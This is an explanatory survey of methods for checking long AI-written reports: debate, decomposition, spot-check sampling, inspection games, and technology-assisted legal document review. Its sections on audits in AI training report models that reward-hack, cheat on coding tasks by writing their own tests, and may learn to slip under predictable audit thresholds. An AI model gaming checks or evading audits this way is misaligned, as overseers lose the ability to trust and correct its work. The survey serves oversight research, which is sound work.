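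Lean's user community certified the proof the next day. They checked four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted earlier that month: whether the formal statement matches the conjecture, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. Only the first requires understanding the conjecture, and the formal statement is a few lines long.

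Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If they had found none, the draft would have been probably right but uncertified, as Hales's proof was after four years of refereeing.

Lean's checks establish that Alpöge's proof is correct, but Torres points out that they don't explain it. A research report also needs qualities other than correctness, and nobody can write a short formal statement of what would make it good.

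### A novel in 200 passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on whole books, mostly novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. They trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary was left. A detail usually had to survive four rounds of summarising to reach the final summary.

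Raters judged each summary only against its immediate input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of the model's own summaries at every level above. They therefore judged the final summary without consulting the book.

Splitting the book into small tasks made each judgment much quicker. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, which was over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. But the split saved time overall only because raters judged just some of the parts. Reading one passage and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes, so doing that for all 200 passages would take over 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and summarising it.

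Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries on 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model hadn't seen in training. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. A 6 is similar to the average score for a human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's.

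Whole-book scores were also significantly lower than the scores for any single level of summarising. Wu and colleagues explain that the final summary contains the errors from every level. Suppose each of the four rounds keeps 90% of what matters in its input. A rater at any level would see a 90% complete summary, but the final one would contain only 66% of what matters in the book.

Scores for the parts were more useful for comparing models. One later version of the model produced noticeably worse book summaries than the version before it, and the researchers had already seen its scores on the parts fall. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer could use such scores to choose the better of two models, though not to tell whether either is good enough.

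Some errors arise because a passage doesn't contain enough context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only the passage might well accept that. Raters at the next level would check a new summary against this one, so they would count it as accurate if it repeated the mistake.

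A theme can also disappear without anyone making a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Their guidelines told raters to penalise unimportant details, so a rater should prefer a passage summary that leaves out a single cold glance. Raters at higher levels then cannot know there were forty such glances. A clue in a mystery may be lost for a similar reason, because it seems unimportant until the reader knows the ending.

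One remedy is to let raters consult the book when the summaries are confusing or contradict each other. Wu and colleagues liked the idea but didn't try it, partly because their models could read so little text at once and partly because it would make the raters' task harder. Access to the book might improve agreement between raters, which fell when they found the input summaries less coherent. It would probably help less with the marriage proposal, because nothing in that summary would prompt a rater to check the book.

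### Arguments judged one step at a time

Evaluators can also divide a long text by the steps of its argument instead of by page. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. The whole argument passed only if every step passed.

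Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 24 of them true. It chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they would on new claims. Even so, accuracy was only 55% when judges saw just the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument also included smaller claims. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. With the smaller claims included, Ought's rules accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

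Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, even though each step contained only a few hundred characters of evidence. Ought hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would do better. But false alarms add up over many steps, as they do over many claims, and a single false alarm at any step can reject a true claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for step-by-step checking, but they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Ought's results suggest that it isn't safe to assume either rate is low.

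Missing context caused errors here too. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. It sounds convincing because the supporting quotations call the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review suggests that they are immature adults, and one is a college graduate, but this was hard to show in a short quotation.

Judges were especially poor at noticing missing evidence. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one set of rules, and in eight, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim said a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history.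 The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review described what the argument lacked.

This test was exploratory. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and the reviews were only about a page long. But the difficulty with missing evidence seems unlikely to go away with longer sources.

### Debates over unread stories

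Debate gives the critic more freedom. Two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them chooses one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for supervising AI systems. In their strict version, the judge settles the whole debate by checking only one small part of the argument. That works if each debater attacks the weakest part of the other's case, because if the weakest part holds up, the rest should too.

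Experiments have mostly used a looser version in which the judge reads the entire exchange. The first results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Extracts from the story made judges more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer didn't help further. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

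Two later studies removed the 90-second limit but still hid the story, except for quotations verified by software. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Both compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

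| Debaters and judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (2023) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| AI debating, people judging (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI debating, AI judging (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read, while the story would take about 20. People who could read the stories answered 89% of similar questions correctly in an earlier study, so the judges lost little accuracy by reading the debate instead. (Khan and colleagues expected people with the text to do better than 89% on their own questions, because they had removed ambiguous ones.)

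An opponent seems to help by making it harder to hide evidence. In the 2023 study, 52% of judges' errors with a single human adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. However, Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued, so debate may only help when the debaters are skilled enough.

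These judges had a narrower task than someone judging a summary, because they had a question and two answers, one of them correct. A debate could settle whether the request in *Pride and Prejudice* was for a dance, but only after someone asked the question. A debate also exposes an omission only if a debater notices it. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

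Follow-up studies suggest that the gains depend on the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate beat a single adviser on every task. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but this second comparison gave mixed results on other tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

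Researchers have also used debate in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as training made debaters stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a system trained with an AI judge learned less often to get high scores without doing the task well when the training included a critic's argument. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which several oversight methods, including debate, all became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

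*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using scientific and technological topics instead of stories. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

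More than four in ten human judges were still wrong after the debate, compared with about one in eight in Khan's study. The false starting beliefs may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Carro's debaters had no hidden story to quote from, so they couldn't show the judge verified quotations. Khan and colleagues think useful debates will need evidence the judge can verify, and leave open whether debate would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as published research. In a debate over a report with 150 sources, each side could probably find genuine quotations to support its case, and the judge would still have to work out what both had omitted.

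## Spot checks and what a sample can show

Spot checks of randomly chosen units are good for estimating how common errors are, but much worse for finding a particular error, because it is probably in the part nobody checked.

### Estimating a rate and finding an error

Suppose a report contains 500 claims, 5 of them wrong, and a rater checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the wrong claims is

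(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) = 0.59

If five of a report's 500 claims are wrong, a rater who checks 50 at random will more often than not find no errors, even if the rater never misjudges a claim. A clean sample still makes it unlikely that the report is full of errors. If 50 of the 500 claims were wrong, the chance of finding none would be only 0.4%. That may be all a developer needs when comparing systems (in LongEval, checking a random half of the clauses left most pairs of summaries in the same order). But it doesn't help a doctor who relies on the report if one of the five wrong claims is the dose of a drug.

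The table shows the chance of finding at least one wrong claim, for a rater who catches every wrong claim they check and for one who catches 70% of them.

| Claims checked | 5 errors, perfect rater | 5 errors, 70% detection | 1 error, perfect rater | 1 error, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 225 | 95% | 85% | 45% | 32% |
| 322 | 99% | 95% | 64% | 45% |
| 475 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% | 67% |
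| 500 | 100% | almost 100% | 100% | 70% |

A perfect rater has to check 225 claims, nearly half the report, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of five errors. If there is only one error, the rater has to check 475. The imperfect rater has to check 322 claims when there are five errors, and can't reach 95% when there is only one, even by checking every claim.

### When a sample finds nothing

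If a share p of all units are defective, the chance that a random sample of n units contains no defective ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if we find no defective units in the sample, we can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no defective units in a sample of 300, the limit is about 1%, and with none in a sample of 50, it is about 6%.

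The size of the collection hardly affects this limit unless the sample makes up a large part of it. If the 300 clean units came from a collection of 50,000, it could still contain almost 500 defects. If they came from the 500-claim report, the report probably contains no more than 3.

The rule assumes the rater catches every defect in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the limit for 300 units rises from 1% to about 1.4% (1% divided by 0.7). The true detection rate may be even lower, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

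### Acceptance sampling and audits

In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a random sample from a delivery of, say, bolts, and accepts the whole delivery if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The table shows how often three such plans would accept large deliveries with different defect rates.

| Plan | 1% defective | 2% defective | 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 60, accept if none are defective | 55% | 30% | 5% |
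| Test 93, accept if at most one is defective | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| Test 124, accept if at most two are defective | 87% | 55% | 5% |

All three plans are equally likely to reject a delivery with 5% defects, but the one with the smallest sample also rejects many good deliveries. A company that accepted an AI-written report only if 60 randomly chosen claims from it were all correct would reject 45% of long reports in which 1% of claims are wrong.

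Financial auditors use similar numbers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who tests whether a company followed a required procedure and can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 items includes no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low, which matches the rule of three (3/60 is 5%). With two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

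Auditors examine every item they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to distort the accounts on its own, and sample only from the rest. Someone checking a report on a drug could likewise verify every dose and then sample the remaining claims.

The standard also covers omissions. Auditors can't discover an unrecorded sale by sampling recorded sales, so they may instead sample shipping documents and look for the matching sales. To find omissions in a summary, a rater could pick random passages from the book and ask whether the summary should have mentioned them. (Lawyers sample the documents that a search has discarded for a similar reason.)

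A larger sample doesn't help if auditors fail to recognise errors in the items they examine. According to the version of the standard in force until 15 December 2026, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for long documents, given that Panko's students missed over a third of the errors in a spreadsheet they had read in full.

### Which units to check

A simple random sample gives every unit the same chance of selection. Raters who have some idea where the errors are can often choose a better sample.

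In a stratified sample, the rater divides the units into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose 20 of the 100 statistics in a report are wrong, but only 4 of its 400 other claims, for an overall error rate of 4.8%. An estimate from a simple random sample of 50 claims would typically be off by 2.9 percentage points. Checking 25 statistics and 25 other claims reduces this to 2.1 points, and it would take a simple random sample of about 87 claims to match that. The rater has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all the claims in the report. If 5 of the 25 statistics are wrong and none of the other sampled claims are, the estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0% = 4%, even though 10% of the sampled claims are wrong.

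Raters can save time by checking whole pages, because claims on the same page often share sources, but those claims may also share errors. Suppose the report with 5 wrong claims has 50 pages of 10 claims each, and all 5 are on one page. Someone who checks 5 random pages has a 90% chance of missing all the errors, compared with 59% for someone who checks 50 claims picked at random from the whole report.

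Checking whole pages also tells you less about the error rate than checking the same number of claims sampled individually. The usual correction divides the number of claims checked by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per page and ρ measures how similar claims on the same page are. With ten claims per page and a ρ of 0.2, checking 50 claims is about as informative as checking 18 sampled individually.

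In a risk-weighted sample, suspicious units have a higher chance of selection. Suppose a rater gives 100 suspicious claims a 40% chance each and the other 400 claims a 2.5% chance each, for an average sample of 50 claims. If four of the five errors are among the suspicious claims, the chance of missing all five is 13%, compared with 59% if every claim had an equal chance of selection. But if all five errors are among the other claims, the chance of missing them all rises to 88%.

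Counting errors in a risk-weighted sample would usually exaggerate the error rate, because the rater checks a larger share of the claims most likely to be wrong. Counting each error as 1 divided by its claim's chance of selection corrects this. An error among the suspicious claims then counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 errors, and one among the others as 1/0.025 = 40. The estimate is right on average, because a claim with a 2.5% chance of selection appears in an average of one sample out of 40. But a single error found among the less suspicious claims adds 8 percentage points to the estimated error rate of a 500-claim report. The correction also can't account for claims that had no chance of selection.

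### Combining human and machine judgments

An AI judge can check every unit, but if it is biased, checking more units won't remove the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of human labels with many machine predictions. Suppose an AI judge marks 6% of 10,000 claims as wrong. People check a random sample of 300 and find 4% wrong, while the judge marked 7% of the same 300 as wrong. The judge seems to overstate the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 6% − 3% = 3%. If the judge and the people mostly agree about which claims are wrong, this estimate is more precise than the 4% from the human sample alone.

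The original method could be less precise than human labels alone when the machine's predictions were poor. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on comparisons between machine translation systems. They used human scores for 20 to 200 segments and automatic scores for 800 more. When they used only a language model's automatic scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Adding the human scores brought this close to 95% and made the intervals narrower than those from human scores alone.

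If automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels they save is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences on the same pairs of outputs. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and saving half requires a correlation of 0.71. In tests by Gao and colleagues, actual savings closely followed this prediction. Adding automatic scores to 80 human scores consistently improved the detection of real differences between systems, but not by much.

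Evaluators can also compare two systems with fewer human scores by scoring both on the same segments. Using different segments for each system increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. With a 181% increase, evaluators would need nearly three times as many human scores for the same precision.

Researchers can also ask people to label the units on which the machine is least reliable. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes an estimator for such samples, which divides each human correction by the unit's chance of selection, as in a risk-weighted sample. Ideally, that chance is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on similar units. In practice, researchers must guess this size, for example by asking a language model how uncertain it is. Poor guesses can make the estimate less precise than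 one from a simple random sample, so the paper proposes a sampling rule designed to be at least as precise as both simple random sampling and sampling based on the guesses.

These methods treat the human labels as correct, so any errors people miss will bias the estimate. They also estimate averages, so they don't show which dose is wrong.

### Authors who expect a check

An author who knows which 50 of 500 claims a rater will check can perfect those and neglect the other 450. The rater would find no errors in the sample, and the rule of three would put the error rate below 6%, even if most of the report were wrong. The rater should therefore choose the sample after the author can no longer change the work. The choice should also be unpredictable, which rules out checking every tenth claim or only the statistics.

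Authors may still cut corners and hope not to be caught. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, first for arms control and later for auditing and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In the basic game, an author gains g by cutting corners and incurs a penalty p if caught. An inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r for catching a violation.

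*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard solution. If either side were predictable, the other could exploit that, so both choose at random. The author cuts corners with probability k/r, and the inspector inspects with probability g/p.

Suppose cutting corners saves an author one hour and the penalty is ten hours of extra work. The inspector then inspects 10% of the time. Raising the penalty to 20 hours reduces inspections to 5%, but the author cuts corners as often as before, because k/r hasn't changed. Heavier penalties would make authors more careful if inspections stayed the same, but inspectors would then find fewer violations and have less reason to inspect.

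This result assumes that inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If an organisation commits to checking 10% of reports whatever it finds, any penalty above ten times the gain should deter an author who only weighs the expected penalty against the gain. The timing of checks should still be unpredictable. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a few inspections to use over many periods, and the best strategy is to decide at random in each period whether to use one.

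Real people also behave differently from what the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a game in which some could steal from each other and others could inspect them. Raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 reduced both theft and inspection, whereas the theory predicted that people would steal half the time at either penalty. Simulations by Ishikawa and Fontanari also suggest that large penalties can work in finite populations, but that the size of the penalty stops mattering when inspectors are extremely rare.

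### Keeping the checkers careful

The people who check also need a reason to be careful. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses reviewers who are paid for accuracy when they correct an AI system's output. Suppose checking a claim carefully takes 50 cents' worth of effort, and the AI system gets one claim in 100 wrong. Careful checking changes the answer only once in 100 claims, so a reviewer would have to earn $50 more for a correct answer than for a wrong one to make the effort worthwhile. If the error rate is one in 1,000, the difference has to be $500.

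Random checks of the reviewers' answers don't solve this problem, because a reviewer who accepts everything is still almost always right. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the AI system's errors become rarer.

One way to reward reviewers for careful checking is to plant errors and pay for each one they catch. If 5% of claims contain a planted error and catching one pays $10, a careful reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per claim from these, however accurate the AI system is. The theory behind this scheme assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and the scheme requires that they can't tell which errors are planted.

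### Deterrence in AI training

When an AI system learns from rewards, an audit can discourage errors by lowering the reward for each one it catches. Moya, Thornley and Lin's *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why developers need audits when they train a system with an imperfect automatic test. The test gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong ones it accepts, so developers can't tell from its results which accepted answers are wrong.

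Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether rare, severe penalties work as well as frequent, mild ones. They trained a small language model to earn high scores from an imperfect reward model, and used two better reward models to audit randomly chosen answers. An audited answer received the better models' score, minus a penalty if the imperfect model had overrated it by too much. They kept the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty rate the same in every condition with penalties. AI judges then compared the model's answers with those it gave before this training.

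| Chance of an audit | Fine rate | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe penalties barely helped. One likely reason is that a few heavily penalized answers dominated each training update and made it erratic. Frequent audits also provided more scores from the better models, but auditing at a 5% rate without penalties reached only 68.0%, so the penalties seem to have mattered more. The 20% condition used ten times as many audits as the 2% condition, which would mean much more work if people had to do them.

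The researchers also tried a predictable rule, auditing any answer that the imperfect reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, as would happen if the model writing the answers was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

In another experiment, random audits failed to reduce cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems that it could pass by supplying its own tests. The model was already cheating in about a quarter of its answers. The researchers checked a third of the passing answers against the real tests and penalised any cheating they found. When they chose the answers at random, cheating rose to between 46% and 56%, about the same as without audits. When they started with the problems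 on which the fewest attempts had passed, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps, and they needed only half as many checks.

The order mattered because training compared each attempt with 15 others at the same problem. A cheating attempt gained the most when few of the others passed, so catching it in those cases had the largest effect.

This way of scoring also limits the effect of a huge penalty, because one attempt's relative score can't fall below −3.75 however large its penalty. The other 15 attempts then each get about +0.25, including any whose cheating the audit missed. When Li and colleagues checked only 10% of passing answers but used a much heavier penalty, cheating fell to about 2% and then rose to 45% as training continued.

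These two studies may disagree about random audits because cheating was already common in the programming experiment and earned full marks unless an audit caught it. Both studies used small models and assumed the audits were reliable. Li and colleagues warn that if audits consistently miss certain errors, training could push a model towards making them. This is a particular concern for long reports, where human auditors may miss many errors.

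If the auditor is also an AI system in training, it can face the same problem as the human inspectors. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues show in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) that heavier penalties can discourage violations but also give the auditor less reason to look for them. They trained one model to write code and another to check it, and adjusted both models' rewards during training. This reduced hallucinations in the code by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives.

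## Completeness: searching large document collections in lawsuits

Checking a sample of a report's claims can't show what the report leaves out. Lawyers face the same difficulty on a much larger scale when they search a company's files for evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company might have to search millions of emails and hand over every one about shredding documents, except those it may keep secret, such as advice from its lawyers. Federal rules treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but they also tell courts to limit searches that would cost more than they are worth.

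### Recall, precision and elusion

Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a review found. Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that really are relevant. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. Here a company reviews 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 700 | 200 | 900 |
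| Discarded | 300 | 98,800 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 700/1,000, or 70%. Precision is 700/900, or 78%. Elusion is 300/99,100, or 0.3%, which looks excellent even though the company missed 30% of the relevant documents. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) points out that a review can have low elusion without finding anything. If the company discarded all 100,000 documents, elusion would be only 1%.

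High recall isn't enough either, because a company could achieve it by handing over everything. In one airline antitrust case, a defendant produced 3.5 million documents with an estimated recall of 97% and a precision of 17%. The other side had to look for about 600,000 relevant documents among nearly 3 million irrelevant ones.

### Searchers who thought they had found most of it

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested how well legal staff could search the documents from a case about a train accident. For each of 51 requests for information, the searchers had to find at least 75% of the relevant documents. They tried keywords, read the results, and revised their searches until they believed they had reached the target. On average they had found 20% of the relevant documents, according to *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and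 Cormack, 2011).

Average precision was 79%, which may explain the searchers' confidence. Most of what they read was relevant, so the search seemed to be working, and they couldn't see that it had missed documents describing the accident in other words. Blair and Maron thought the searchers couldn't have done much better even if they had known how much was missing. The computer scientist Gerard Salton disagreed, arguing that broader searches would have found more, though with lower precision.

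Participants in a 2009 experiment also overestimated how much they had found. Most thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. Keyword searches also did poorly in the legal part of TREC, the annual comparison of search systems, with average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008.

### Lawyers who disagree about relevance

The obvious alternative is to have people read every document. In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published a study of how consistently lawyers do this, using documents from a government investigation of Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. A team of 225 lawyers had already reviewed the documents, and two new teams independently reviewed a random sample of 5,000 for the study.

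The two new teams agreed on 70% of the documents, mostly by marking them not relevant. Overlap, a stricter measure, is the number of documents that both reviews marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did. It was 28% between the new teams and 16% between each new team and the original review.

With so much disagreement, recall depends heavily on whose judgments count as correct. Measured against the original review, each new team found about half of the relevant documents. A senior lawyer then settled the 1,487 cases in which the new teams disagreed. Measured against those rulings, together with the answers on which the teams agreed, their recall was 77% and 84%. (This second standard flatters both teams, because it counts any mistake they shared as correct.)

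A recall figure means little unless we know who judged which documents were relevant. Grossman and Cormack argue that a single competent reviewer would reach only about 70% recall when an equally competent, independent reviewer is the judge. We can still compare two methods fairly if the same independent judge assesses both.

### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review, people read only part of the collection, and software uses their decisions to choose what they should read next. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe a version called continuous active learning:

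1. Someone finds at least one relevant document, usually with a keyword search.
2. Software scores every unread document by how likely it is to be relevant. One common method, logistic regression, gives each word a weight according to how well it separates relevant from irrelevant documents, then combines the weights of the words in each document.
3. People read some of the top-scoring documents and label them as relevant or not.
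4. The software recalculates its scores using the new labels, and people read the next batch.
5. The cycle continues until it meets a stopping rule.

A simple rule is to stop when people have labelled 1,000 more documents irrelevant than relevant. If they have found 2,000 relevant documents, they stop after rejecting 3,000. In a 2016 test, this worked as well as a more complicated rule for stopping when new relevant documents become scarce. Scarcity near the top of the ranking is only indirect evidence about the documents that nobody reads.

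In another version, people label a few thousand documents to train the software, which then decides about the rest. This saves more work, but a company may hand over secrets that a human reader would have caught.

Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist, produced much of the evidence on these methods. They also developed continuous active learning and own the trademark on its name, so they have an interest in the results.

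### Software-assisted review against reading everything

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study used data from TREC 2009, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Volunteer lawyers wrote seven mock requests for documents, and the study covered five of them. H5, a commercial firm that wrote large numbers of very specific search rules, handled one. A University of Waterloo team that Cormack led handled the other four.

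To evaluate the teams, the organisers had law students or professional reviewers label samples of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack used the final labels to grade the teams and the original reviewers, and estimated how those reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection.

| Request | Recall, with software | Recall, reading everything | Precision, with software | Precision, reading everything |
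|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid transactions | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The teams read 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The evidence that software reduced false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that it found more relevant documents.

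The manual reviewers' precision was low because wrongly marking even 1% of 830,000 irrelevant documents as relevant produces 8,300 false alarms, more than the total number of documents the team handed over for three of the five requests.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classified 65% of the misses as plain errors, such as rejecting an email that asked a colleague for fantasy football dues. They attributed another 31% to misreading the instructions and considered only 4% debatable.

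### Objections and replies

Grossman and Cormack picked the two of eleven TREC teams that they expected to make the best case for software, already knowing that these teams had the best results on the five requests. They corrected their significance tests for the choice among eleven, and the advantage in precision remained. The correction accounts for luck but doesn't show what a typical team would achieve.

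Most teams did much worse. TREC often combines recall and precision in a score called F1, which is high only if both are high. The five chosen reviews averaged an F1 of 80%, while 15 of the 24 reviews submitted that year scored between 2% and 43%. Grossman and Cormack themselves point out that the study shows some assisted reviews can beat reading everything, which isn't a reason to trust every product sold as assisted review.

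The reference standard is harder to defend. Labels were reviewed again only if a team disputed them, and the senior lawyer who ruled on the disputes had advised the teams during their searches. After the appeals, the best recall estimates for four requests rose from under 20% to about 80%. Critics attributed this to bias. Cormack and Grossman reply that small error rates are enough to explain it, because the sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. If the first reviewers wrongly marked even a small share of these as relevant, the teams would appear to have missed thousands of documents. This explanation is plausible, but bias could also have contributed.

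Critics also said that the first reviewers were unskilled or poorly supervised. But those reviewers had more detailed instructions than the teams, and relevant documents were more common in their samples than in the full collection. People miss more when targets are rare, so the reviewers might have done even worse reviewing all 836,165 documents.

Cormack and Grossman's 2017 paper, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, reports two simulations meant to answer these objections. The first used 49 search topics for which three sets of professional assessors, most of them former intelligence analysts, had judged documents more than twenty years earlier. One set's judgments served as the reference. The second set's judgments simulated a person labelling documents for the software, and the third set's settled disagreements between that person and the software.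 The researchers then swapped the roles of the second and third sets.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| One assessor reads what the software selects | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| A second assessor also settles disagreements | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

With software, a single assessor who read 4% of the collection achieved about the same recall as a manual review of the whole collection. Recall was higher than in the manual review only when a second assessor helped, and a second assessor might have improved the manual review too. The software showed the assessor 94% of the relevant documents, but the assessor rejected many of them, and these rejections accounted for most of the misses.

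The second simulation used 401,960 emails from the office of a former governor of Virginia, which the state archivist Roger Christman had already classified. More than two years later, Christman judged a sample again without seeing his first answers, and two months after that he ruled on the cases where the two sets of answers differed. His own first and second judgments overlapped by only 60% to 81% across three tasks. Measured against his final rulings, the software-assisted review had an average recall of 93% and the original review 95%, a difference that could be due to chance. Precision was 88% for the assisted review and 83% for the original.

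The software saved more reading when the relevant emails were rarer. Christman would have had to read 10% of the collection to find emails that the state had to preserve for a legal case. The figure was 87% for identifying records worth archiving, which made up more than a third of the remaining emails.

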